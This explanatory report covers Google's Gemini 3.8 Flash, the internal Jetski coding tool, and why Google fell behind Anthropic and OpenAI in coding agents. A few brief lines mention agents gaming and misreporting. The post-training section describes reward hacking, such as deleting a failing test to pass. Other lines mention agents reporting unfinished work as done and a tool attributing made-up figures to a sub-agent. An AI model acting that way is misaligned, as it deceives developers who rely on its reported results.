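# Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google's effort to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI coding

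## What are Gemini 3.8 Flash, Jetski and the rival coding models?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a large language model that Google released on 2 September 2026 as part of its Gemini family. These models take in text, and often images or sound, and reply in text. Google presents Gemini 3.8 Flash as a model for writing software and other work that takes many steps. The day before the release, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google engineers had tried the model under the codename "Skimaki" in Jetski, an in-house coding tool, and preferred it to Anthropic's Opus models.

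The report came at an awkward time for Google. Gizmodo's *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping* (2026) describes a popular view that the company finished 2025 at the top of the AI field, then lost its place in 2026, when coding agents became the main trend. A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by itself over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Google was trying to match the agents from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

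### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Early AI coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time, but later ones could carry out whole tasks. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), an account of a project at a Brazilian technology company, dates this change to early 2024, when products such as Devin and Cursor drew attention for this ability.

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and a customer complains that she paid for delivery on an order of exactly €50. A developer pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix. The developer does not know where the bug is, and the shop's code may contain thousands of files.

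A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. The software around it sends it the developer's request and a list of tools. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), a test of agents on building 3D games, prints the list for Antigravity, Google's public tool for building software with coding agents. The list includes separate tools for searching files for a phrase, listing a folder, replacing part of a file and searching the web. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the details, such as the phrase to look for. The software then runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

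For the delivery bug, the run might go like this:

1. The model calls for a search for the word "delivery". A dozen files contain it, and one of them holds the shop's pricing rules.
2. The model opens that file. One line makes delivery free when the total is *greater than* 50, so an order of exactly €50 misses out.
3. The model writes a test, which is a short program that puts through a €50 order and checks that delivery costs nothing. The test fails, as it should while the bug is still there.
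4. The model changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" and runs the test again. It passes.
5. The model runs the shop's other tests. One now fails, because the basket page has its own copy of the old rule and shows a different delivery charge from the checkout.
6. The model corrects the copy, runs everything once more, gets a full set of passes and writes a short summary. The developer reads the change and accepts it.

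The agent found the second fault because it could run the tests and keep working based on the result. A chatbot that only proposed the corrected line would have left the basket page wrong.

### The model and its harness

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It gives the model tools, standing instructions and access to the code, and runs it in a loop until the model stops calling tools. *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a harness as a collection of prompts, code files and other technical assets.

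Building a coding agent takes a lot of work. Zup already had an AI product for programmers when it looked into adding file editing, command execution and repeated tool calls. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* reports that this would have required substantial changes to its code editor extensions, the backend and the layer that connects to the model. Two developers instead built a small separate prototype, which grew into a tool that the company's programmers use every day.

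The same model can run in different harnesses, and its results can change when it does. When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, the tool could run models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google's own. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) includes ratings for two older Anthropic models inside and outside Antigravity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.0 in each of three runs outside it and 4.0 in one run inside. Claude Opus 4.6 was rated lower inside, averaging 3.25 in one run, compared with between 4.0 and 5.0 in several runs outside. One run per model inside Antigravity is too little to rank the harnesses, and the Opus runs outside also used a different prompt. But anyone who has used a model in only one tool, including a Google engineer using Jetski, is judging the model and the tool together.

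### Tokens and effort levels

Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word and in English average roughly three-quarters of a word. AI companies charge developers for each token the model reads or writes. An agent can use many tokens on a small task, because the model has to read the record of earlier steps at each new one. In the shop example, the pricing file that the model opened at step 2 is still part of the text it reads at step 6. The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

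Many current models also write out their reasoning, which consists of tokens too, before they answer or call a tool. The effort level sets how much reasoning the model does. At low effort, a model might change the one faulty line in the pricing file and stop, while at high effort it is more likely to run the other tests and come across the basket page. The title of *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* states its main finding, but the study was observational, so something other than effort may explain part of the difference in reliability.

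### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The model predicts the next token in passages from a huge body of text and code, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right tokens slightly more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and programming languages this way, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

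Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves and solves tasks. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, and they rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Code suits this method because a computer can do the scoring. A company can set thousands of tasks like the delivery bug, let the model try each one several times, run the tests and reinforce the attempts that pass. But a model can also pass by exploiting the check, for instance by deleting the failing test, which researchers call reward hacking.

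A company can run further post-training on a model it already has, which is usually much quicker than pretraining a new one.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google sells its main Gemini models in two lines. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper, and Pro models are larger and meant to be more capable. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* places Flash between Pro, which Google recommends for deep reasoning, and Flash-Lite, an even lighter line for high-volume work. The guide calls Flash the "primary agentic workhorse", meaning the model Google expects developers to use for most agents.

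Google's newest model for coding work in September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came from its cheaper line. Its newest Pro model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February and still labelled a preview. In May, Android Central's *Google thinks Gemini 3.5 Flash can finally make AI agents more useful* reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow within about a month. It had not appeared by the time Gemini 3.8 Flash came out, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash could land any day now* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Google had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro and might not release another Pro model before Gemini 4.

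Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had released three weeks earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the public information sheet from the company's AI division, refers readers to the 3.7 Flash sheet for the architecture, training data and hardware. The new model accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives the exact limits as 1,048,576 tokens of input and 65,536 tokens of output, which Google rounds to 1M and 64K. The input limit is roughly three-quarters of a million English words, enough for a sizeable codebase but far too little for all the code at a company like Google. The model's knowledge runs to March 2026 on some subjects and only to January 2025 on others, which an agent can partly make up for by searching the web.

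Developers can set the effort level to low, medium (the default) or high. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* attributes the gains over 3.7 Flash to the new model being designed to take extra reasoning steps on complex tasks and call tools repeatedly. It can therefore use more tokens, especially at higher effort, and Google suggests that customers who prioritize economy lower the setting or stay with 3.7 Flash.

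Programmers can use the model in Antigravity or connect their own software to it, businesses get it through Gemini Enterprise, and paying subscribers get it in the Gemini app. Google also released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a version for finding and repairing security flaws. It limits access to approved defenders, such as government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of widely used software.

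### Jetski and Antigravity

Google has published little about Jetski, and most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* identifies it as Google's internal AI coding tool. One image 404 Media saw, from May 2026, shows Jetski attributing some made-up figures to a "secondary sub-agent", so the tool can evidently hand part of a job to a second agent. In late August, Business Insider obtained images of a preview of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Google had opened to staff in Jetski, according to a Chinese summary of its report, 凤凰网科技's *AI竞赛白热化 谷歌新模型刚上线员工已开测下一版* (2026).

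Antigravity is much better documented. Google launched it on 18 November 2025, the same day as Gemini 3 Pro. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, describes it as a desktop application for programming with agents that at first glance looks much like the existing editor Cursor. Gergely (2026), in *The Pulse*, calls the first version pretty much a clone of Windsurf, a coding editor whose team Google had acquired for $2.4 billion in July 2025. In May 2026, a redesign called Antigravity 2.0 split the product into two applications.

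No reliable source confirms that Jetski is Antigravity under an internal name. The nearest thing to an official statement is a reply posted on Google's behalf in April 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), to a claim that Google's engineers were slow to adopt AI. According to the reply, more than 40,000 of them use coding agents each week, and employees have "our own versions" of Antigravity and of Gemini CLI, another Google coding tool. Jetski could well be one of those versions, but the reply does not name it. Google also uses the public name for work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Google Adds a Knowledge Work Layout to Its Antigravity AI App* reported that in November 2026 Google said tens of thousands of its non-engineering staff use Antigravity each week. The two tools probably share a good deal, but how much is unknown, so experience with one is only a rough guide to the other.

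### The rival models and tools

Anthropic's models are all named Claude. Opus is a line of large models, Sonnet 5 belongs to a mid-sized line, and Fable is a separate line. Opus 5 was the current Opus model when Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. OpenAI's models that week included two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra. Deutscher reported that Google compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with Opus 5 and Sol on 16 tests in its launch material. Mehta named Fable and Sol as the models to catch.

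Anthropic and OpenAI also make their own harnesses, called Claude Code and Codex respectively. The reference list of *SlackBench* (2026), a test of agents on collaborative projects, describes Claude Code as "an agentic coding tool" and the command-line version of Codex as a "lightweight coding agent that runs in your terminal". The terminal is the window where programmers type commands.

| Company | Models in early September 2026 | Coding tools |
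|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity (public), Jetski (internal) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable | Claude Code |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex |

### Gemini releases, November 2025 to September 2026

Google released models much faster from May onwards, and all of them were Flash models. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) covers the period from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last three arrived within about six weeks.

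| Release | Model | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Same day as Antigravity |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Still a preview in September |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Launch at I/O, Google's annual developer conference |
| Late July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | First of the releases about three weeks apart |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Starting point for 3.8 Flash |
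| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Same day as the restricted Cyber version |

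## What did the September 2026 report say, and what does the engineers' preference show?

The Wall Street Journal published its report on Tuesday 1 September 2026. The article is paywalled, so the details below come from outlets that read it. The fullest summary is *编程追赶OpenAI与Anthropic* (2026), from the Chinese-language technology news site IT之家. Gizmodo and Mehta wrote shorter summaries in English.

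### The Journal's claims

According to IT之家, the Journal reported that Google was about to release Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model with much stronger coding abilities and the internal codename "Skimaki". It could arrive as early as Wednesday. In comparison tests in Jetski, engineers preferred it to Anthropic's Opus. Internal test results also showed that the model had significantly narrowed Google's coding gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also covered the change of leadership at Google DeepMind and the abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro.

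The Journal's claims about the new model came from anonymous insiders, according to Gizmodo, which credits them with the phrase "significantly upgraded coding capabilities". The web address of the Journal's article, which Mehta links to, includes the words "said to narrow gap on coding ability". The Journal therefore seems to have presented the narrower gap as a claim from its sources, not as a result it had checked.

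| Claim | Evidence on 1 September | Position after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Google will release Gemini 3.8 Flash, perhaps on Wednesday | Anonymous insiders | Google released it on Wednesday |
| Its codename is "Skimaki" | Anonymous insiders | Still rests on the insiders |
| Staff tried it in Jetski | Anonymous insiders, plus images that Business Insider obtained in August | Two news organizations reported it separately |
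| Engineers preferred it to Opus | Anonymous insiders | Still rests on the insiders |
| It narrows the gap in coding | Anonymous insiders | Outsiders could now test the model themselves |

The sources had the right name and day, so they evidently knew Google's plans. That makes it likely that engineers compared the model with Opus. It is weaker evidence that the sources described the result fairly, because people who leak news about their employer's product can choose which results to pass on. If Google ran several comparisons and Opus won some, the public might have heard only about the one that Gemini won.

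Shao, writing the day after the release, cites the Journal several times, including on the extra researchers and computing power Google had put into coding. She does not repeat the engineers' preference. Her comparison with Opus uses outside test results, which were available by then.

### Business Insider's report on the preview

Business Insider's report on the staff preview in Jetski was out by 27 August in the United States. 凤凰网科技 and IT之家's *Pro和Flash“冰火两重天”，曝谷歌内部开始测试Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) summarized the report in Beijing, where the date was already 28 August. One employee testing the preview told Business Insider that it felt clearly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash, but that it was too early for a full verdict.

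This supports the Journal's account of the testing, but not of the engineers' preference. One employee compared the preview with Google's previous model, and neither summary mentions a comparison with Opus.

凤凰网科技 adds that some AI enthusiasts thought they had spotted Gemini 3.8 Flash on Arena AI, a model comparison website where Google had previously tested unreleased models. The article includes the tester's warning against drawing conclusions too soon, but the headline mentions only that performance had "clearly improved".

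### How the claim changed in retelling

Two articles similarly repeated the Journal's claim about Opus. *Google Schedules Gemini 3.8 Flash Release for Wednesday* (Shaw, 2026) retold the story without naming the Journal or any other source. *Gemini 3.8，明日登场*, by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, credited the Journal but used much stronger language.

| Outlet | Wording of the comparison |
|---|---|
| IT之家 | Engineers preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash to Opus |
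| Gizmodo | "Apparently coders say they like it better" than Claude Opus |
| Mehta | Engineers "reportedly found" it "better than Anthropic's Opus (unspecified version)" |
| Shaw | Engineers "preferred" it, but in the opening sentence testing "showed stronger coding performance" |
| 新智元 | It crushed Opus outright (直接碾压) |

In the first two versions, some engineers used two models and preferred one. Shaw's opening sentence presents this preference as a fact about the model, as if Google had measured the code and found it better. 新智元 adds a huge margin, although no other account gives one. A reader who saw only that version would expect Gemini 3.8 Flash to beat Opus easily on any coding job.

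Further down, Shaw is more careful and writes that the real test is whether the public version keeps the advantage engineers saw inside Google.

### Missing details of the comparison

None of these accounts gives the details that a reader would need to judge the comparison:

- How many engineers took part, and how did Google choose them? People who volunteer to try a new Gemini model may like Gemini more than their colleagues do.
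- Which Opus model did they use? Shaw reports that development of Gemini 3.8 Flash had begun months earlier, so some engineers may have compared it with a version older than Opus 5.
- What were the effort levels? Opus at low effort is a weaker opponent than Opus at its maximum. For one outside coding test, Shao does give the settings, which were high for Gemini and maximum for Opus 5.
- What were the tasks? A model might do well on small fixes and badly on changes that touch fifty files.
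- Did the engineers know which model was which?
- How large was the margin, and could an engineer call it a tie?
- Were they judging the finished code, or what it was like to work with the agent?

The engineers also used the model before its release. Google could have changed it afterwards, for better or worse.

### Other reasons to prefer a model

Engineers could have preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash even if its code was no better than Opus's, possibly because of the harness, Jetski. Google built Jetski for its own engineers and had good reason to tune it to Gemini. Suppose Jetski's editing tool requires the model to copy the old line exactly before writing the new one. A model trained on this format will rarely make a mistake, while one trained on a different format may get the spacing wrong, receive an error message and have to try again. The engineer would then find the second model clumsier,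 even if both ended up with the same fix.

The effect can be large enough for programmers to notice. In February, StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a software team's running notes on the models it uses, warned anyone evaluating Gemini 3.1 that a "customtools" variant of the Pro model "may significantly outperform" the ordinary preview, depending on the harness. If two variants of one Google model can differ this much, an Anthropic model in a Google harness could easily be at a disadvantage. Google could have checked for this by also running Opus in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but no account mentions such a check.

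Speed can also win people over. Take an invented case in which a fast model needs 4 minutes for an attempt and gets 60% of attempts right, while a slow model needs 10 minutes and gets 75% right. The engineer checks every attempt and asks for a new one if it is wrong. On average, the time to a correct result is the time for one attempt and one check, divided by the success rate:

| Time to check one attempt | Fast model | Slow model |
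|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 73 minutes | 67 minutes |

An engineer who can check code quickly would sensibly choose the fast model, even though the slow one writes correct code more often. The slow model becomes the better choice when checking takes a long time.

Gemini 3.8 Flash may not have been the faster model in Jetski, even though it belongs to the Flash line. Shao reports that it took more steps and wrote more tokens than Opus 5 in the outside coding test. Speed is therefore a weaker explanation for the engineers' preference than it would be if this were an ordinary Flash model.

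A model's familiarity with Google's code could also explain the engineers' preference. Google's programmers use many in-house libraries and tools that outsiders never see, so an outside model has to infer their behavior from the files. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, which relays reporting by The Information, describes a Google effort to train models on its own code for internal use. Google cannot release those models, but it can use them to improve models that it does release.

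There is no report that the version of Gemini 3.8 Flash in Jetski had this training. If it did, the engineers were judging a model that nobody outside Google can use, and other companies with their own code, such as banks or games studios, should not expect the same advantage.

Engineers may also favour their own company's product, especially when they know which one it is. Images that Business Insider obtained showed the name "Gemini 3.8 Flash Preview" in Jetski, so the label "Skimaki" did not hide the model's identity from all staff. The comparison with Opus could still have been a separate, blind test.

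But loyalty probably did not decide the result by itself. Internal memes published by 404 Media show that Google's staff can be harsh about the company's AI, and an engineer with a deadline has good reason to pick whichever tool works. The harness seems the most serious of these explanations because it would have affected every engineer in the comparison, including those who wanted Opus to win.

### What engineers notice and benchmarks miss

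A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. Code benchmarks are usually scored by running tests, which cannot measure everything a programmer cares about. Two agents could fix the online shop whose checkout and basket page each had a copy of the faulty delivery rule in different ways. One corrects both copies, while the other puts the rule in one place and makes both pages use it. Both changes pass all the tests, so a benchmark would score them the same. An engineer would probably prefer the second, because the next person to change the rule will only have to do it once.

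Engineers also give an agent vague requests, change their minds halfway and ask why it did something. They notice when it edits files unnecessarily or reports unfinished work as done. According to Capital Brief, Google's coding team was working on long tasks that require a model to read through files and understand what the user wants. A few weeks of daily use tests those skills better than most short benchmark tasks.

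Google's engineers are also well placed to judge coding models. Mehta cites Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. People who review that much AI-written code know its usual faults. Their work is also private, so a rival model is unlikely to have been trained on the tasks, as people often worry has happened with public benchmarks.

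The engineers' preference is useful to Google even if part of it comes from the harness. Google wants its programmers to stop asking for a competitor's model, and for that it needs Gemini and Jetski to be good in combination. A customer choosing between Gemini and Opus for a different tool learns much less from the preference.

### How a preference test works

In a careful preference test, testers show each person the same task done by two models, hide the models' names, shuffle the order and record every vote. Public leaderboards work similarly. On WebDev Arena, a visitor asks for a web app, two unnamed models build it, and the visitor votes before learning which model built which app.

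The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings. In the usual formula, a model whose rating is *D* points higher than its opponent's should win this share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Even a clear ratings lead of 70 points corresponds to winning only about 60% of votes.

Even blind votes measure more than code quality. Google's May 2025 announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, reported that the model ranked first on WebDev Arena and described the leaderboard as a measure of preference for "aesthetically pleasing and functional web apps". Voters could therefore prefer an attractive page with a hidden bug to a plain one that works.

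The number of voters matters too. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 Google engineers compare the two models and 18 of them, or 60%, prefer Gemini. The 30 are only a sample, and another 30 might vote differently. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of preference rates among all the engineers that would fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

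Here *p* is the share who prefer Gemini (0.6), *n* is the number of engineers (30) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 42% to 75%. It includes 50%, so the engineers as a whole might be evenly split, or a small majority might prefer Opus. If they were evenly split, 18 or more engineers in a random group of 30 would still prefer Gemini about 18% of the time.

| Invented result | Share preferring Gemini | 95% interval |
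|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 180 of 300 | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |

Only the last two rows would be good evidence of a real preference, though "engineers preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash" would be a fair description of any row. A larger group does not correct a biased comparison. If Jetski makes Opus clumsy, it does so for all 300 engineers, and the narrower interval only gives a more exact measure of how much people like Gemini in Jetski.

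### METR's trial of developers' judgement

A 2025 randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, offers evidence on how well programmers can tell whether an AI tool is helping them. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and collected 246 real tasks from those projects. They randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

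Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Most of them kept using Cursor after the trial, so they evidently liked the tool even though it had slowed them down.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers returning from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included no effect, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

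METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

The newer figures do not remove the gap in the first trial between what METR's developers believed and what was measured, and that gap is what matters for Jetski. But those developers had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. Google's engineers had an easier job if they saw both models attempt the same task, because they could compare the results directly. If they used Gemini one week and Opus another, they relied on memory and general impressions, much as METR's developers did.

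Google could settle much of this from its own records by checking how often engineers kept each model's changes, how long the tasks took, and how many of the changes later had to be undone. No outlet that summarized the Journal's article mentions such figures.

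## Why had Google fallen behind in coding, and what did it change?

Less than a year before the Skimaki report, Google looked like the leader in AI. It released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and a week later Bloomberg's *Google, the Sleeping Giant in Global AI Race, Now ‘Fully Awake’* (2025) reported immediate praise for the model's reasoning and coding. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini's test results and fast-growing popularity pushed OpenAI into a "code red", an internal emergency, to defend ChatGPT.

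Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that updates from Anthropic and OpenAI soon ended Google's lead and had it trying to catch up again. By early August 2026, Google's strongest released model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the company's overall index, and that Google's models lagged significantly on tests of coding agents.

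### The shift to coding agents

After Gemini 3, AI companies competed less over chatbots and more over agents that could work on software. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article from April, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gained momentum with businesses by focusing on coding tools. Keith Zhai, co-founder of the startup TinyFish, told Bloomberg that coding was "the single easiest way to actually make money". He said that many Silicon Valley engineers switched between Claude Code and Codex, and that Google often did not come up.

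Coding tools also led to other products. Nolan gives the example of Anthropic's Cowork, which uses the same technology as Claude Code to organize files and draft documents for people who do not program. A company with a weak coding agent was therefore also at a disadvantage in building office agents.

Google had set its priorities before this was obvious. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A DeepMind employee who worked on model training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). The two anonymous sources could be the same person, so the second article may add little to the first.

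### Pichai's admission in May

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview recorded the day after Gemini 3.5 Flash launched that Google was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, following instructions and long tasks (Hard Fork, *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). He considered Gemini very capable at text, voice and reasoning.

Pichai said Gemini was very good at building the visible part of a website from a single request, but other companies were ahead on long tasks in complicated codebases. This helps to explain why people praised Gemini 3's coding a few months earlier. Someone trying out a new model often asks for a web page or a small game, which the model can write from scratch in one go. To fix the online shop's delivery bug, however, an agent has to find the right file among thousands, run the tests and notice that the basket page has its own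 copy of the rule.

He blamed part of the gap on a lack of data. He said Google did not quite have a product like Claude Code or the editor Cursor, where many programmers used Anthropic's models. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* describes the problem as a missing feedback loop. Suppose a developer rejects an agent's first change because it broke the basket page, explains the problem and accepts the second attempt. If the terms of use allow it, the company can train its next model on the task and both attempts. A better model attracts more developers, whose tasks can provide more training data.

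Google had several coding products, but none that serious developers used all day. Besides Antigravity, The Star lists Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio and Jules.

Pichai hoped that Google's own programmers would supply some of the missing data by using Antigravity. He said their token use was doubling every week. That rate cannot last long, since it would multiply use by about 1,000 in ten weeks. Token use also measures how much text the models processed, not how good their code was.

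Pichai also thought timing mattered, because each lab trains its big models on its own schedule and the lead shifts as they come out. If he was right, Google's next flagship should have brought the company back towards the lead.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, on 19 May with Gemini 3.5 Flash. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* quotes the company's blog post, which said that staff were already using the model and that Google looked forward to "rolling it out next month". Google did not release it in June.

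Bloomberg reported on 16 July that the model was months behind schedule because Google was trying to improve it, particularly at coding. Google had updated the training data in late June to make the model better at coding, but one insider called the results disappointing, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3% after Bloomberg's report, Babu wrote for Reuters.

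Google had publicly promised the model by the end of June, only about two weeks earlier, so a delay of "months" is longer than that promise would suggest. The Next Web says that many people had expected the model at the May conference, and Google may also have had an earlier internal date. Cai puts the delay at two months by August.

Bloomberg's sources blamed the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro on coding, and two of Cai's sources said Google had delayed the model after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding. The US government was another possible cause, though no outlet reported that it had held up the model. Babu reports that government requests had already delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had switched off its most advanced models for part of June after an export control order. Google said it too was "productively engaged with the U.S. government".

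In early August, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the model was still in testing. On 1 September, the Journal reported that Google had discarded its candidates, the trained versions it was considering for release. According to IT之家, they had improved too little on Flash. A small improvement would give customers little reason to pay for the more expensive Pro line. Google's frequent Flash releases also made the target harder to reach. In May, a new Pro model had to beat Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by mid-August the target was Gemini 3.7 Flash.

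Shao found that Google's website still listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" two days after the Journal's article, although the company had already turned to Gemini 4.

### What Google's employees blamed

Bloomberg's July report drew on ten current and former employees. Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quotes it at length, and 杨's *谷歌大跌5%！报道：Gemini旗舰模型发布延期，编程能力提升不及预期* summarizes it in detail in Chinese.

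The employees said several layers of people had a say in each release, because Google builds its models into Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products. A version that codes better might answer search questions more slowly, for example, which would give the search team reason to object. Anthropic has far fewer products to protect. One former employee compared aligning every department at Google to trying to boil an ocean.

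Google's teams also competed with each other. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android group were all building coding tools for developers, and employees said it was hard to get enough resources for any one product. Kathy Korevec, who oversaw Jules before she moved to OpenAI in April, complained of "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways" in a post quoted by The Star. Google co-founder Sergey Brin and others had pushed for a faster move into AI coding, but two former employees told Bloomberg that competing factions slowed that effort.

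Google was also slow to use AI on its own software. At first it restricted staff from using Gemini to write or analyse its code, because it feared that private code would leak into training data. 杨 reports that Google relaxed the rule only after missing many chances to experiment. The restriction left Google with even less feedback on Gemini, because its tens of thousands of programmers could have been giving the model hard tasks from the start.

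According to Li, in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, other engineers resisted because they believed that people should write all important code to meet Google's standards. Still others wanted to use the internal tools but ran into capacity limits because they were competing with the rest of the company for computing power.

Most staff could not use Claude Code or Codex instead. The Star reports that Google banned competing tools for security reasons but granted exceptions, and that some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code. Engineers preferred Gemini 3.8 Flash to Opus in Jetski, but unless Google widened access for that comparison, those who took part either came from a few research teams or had little practice with Opus at work.

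People who are unhappy or have already left may be more willing to talk to reporters, so these accounts probably lean negative. The gap itself is not in doubt, because Pichai had admitted it and a spokesperson told Nolan that Google needed to improve at coding and agents. The causes are less certain. Google already had many layers of management and overlapping teams in November 2025, when Gemini 3 led its rivals. Bureaucracy can explain why Google released models slowly, but it does not by itself explain why they were weak at coding in particular.

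Coding's low priority explains that better. Two of Cai's sources linked this low priority to the company's structure. They said computing power was short, Gemini's many project leaders disagreed about how to use it, and coding got too little.

### Departures

Several prominent people left Google during 2026, and some of them had been working on coding or leading Gemini.

| Person | Work at Google | Departure |
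|---|---|---|
| Kathy Korevec | Oversaw the coding tool Jules | April, to OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-led Gemini | June, to OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Nobel laureate who was working on AI coding by April | June, to Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals | Gemini's original technical co-leads | August, to start a company |

Google lost Shazeer after paying more than $2 billion to bring him and part of the team at his startup, Character.ai, to the company, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

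Bloomberg's sources linked the departures to frustration at being behind. Employees also told Nolan about exhaustion from 60-hour weeks and the chance to get rich by joining a rival before it went public. Some staff resigned over Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI.

Google disputed that low morale was holding back its models. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Google could still have suffered serious losses, because an attrition rate counts the co-leader of Gemini the same as a new graduate. But most of these people left after Google had fallen behind, so their departures explain its slow progress in the summer better than they explain the original gap.

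### The 75% figure

Google replied to Bloomberg that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and pointed to its own use of AI. In April, it had announced that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it. The share had been 50% the previous autumn, according to Li.

Some other outlets changed the claim. The Next Web dropped the word "new", which makes the figure sound as if it covered all the code Google has built up over decades. Mehta, writing in Android Authority, called the code "vibe coded", a term that usually means accepting an AI's code with little or no review. Google said its engineers do review it.

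Even in Google's own wording, the figure shows only who or what produced the code. It does not show how much work people saved. Here are two invented ways for the share to rise from 50% to 75%, counted in lines of new code:

| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous autumn | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| April, if people write as much as before | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| April, if people write half as much | 50 | 150 | 75% |

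If people write as much code as before, they have saved no writing time and have 300 lines of AI code to check instead of 100. That may still be worthwhile if the extra lines do something useful, but a model that writes needlessly long code would produce the same share of AI-written code. If people write half as much as before, AI has replaced some of their writing.

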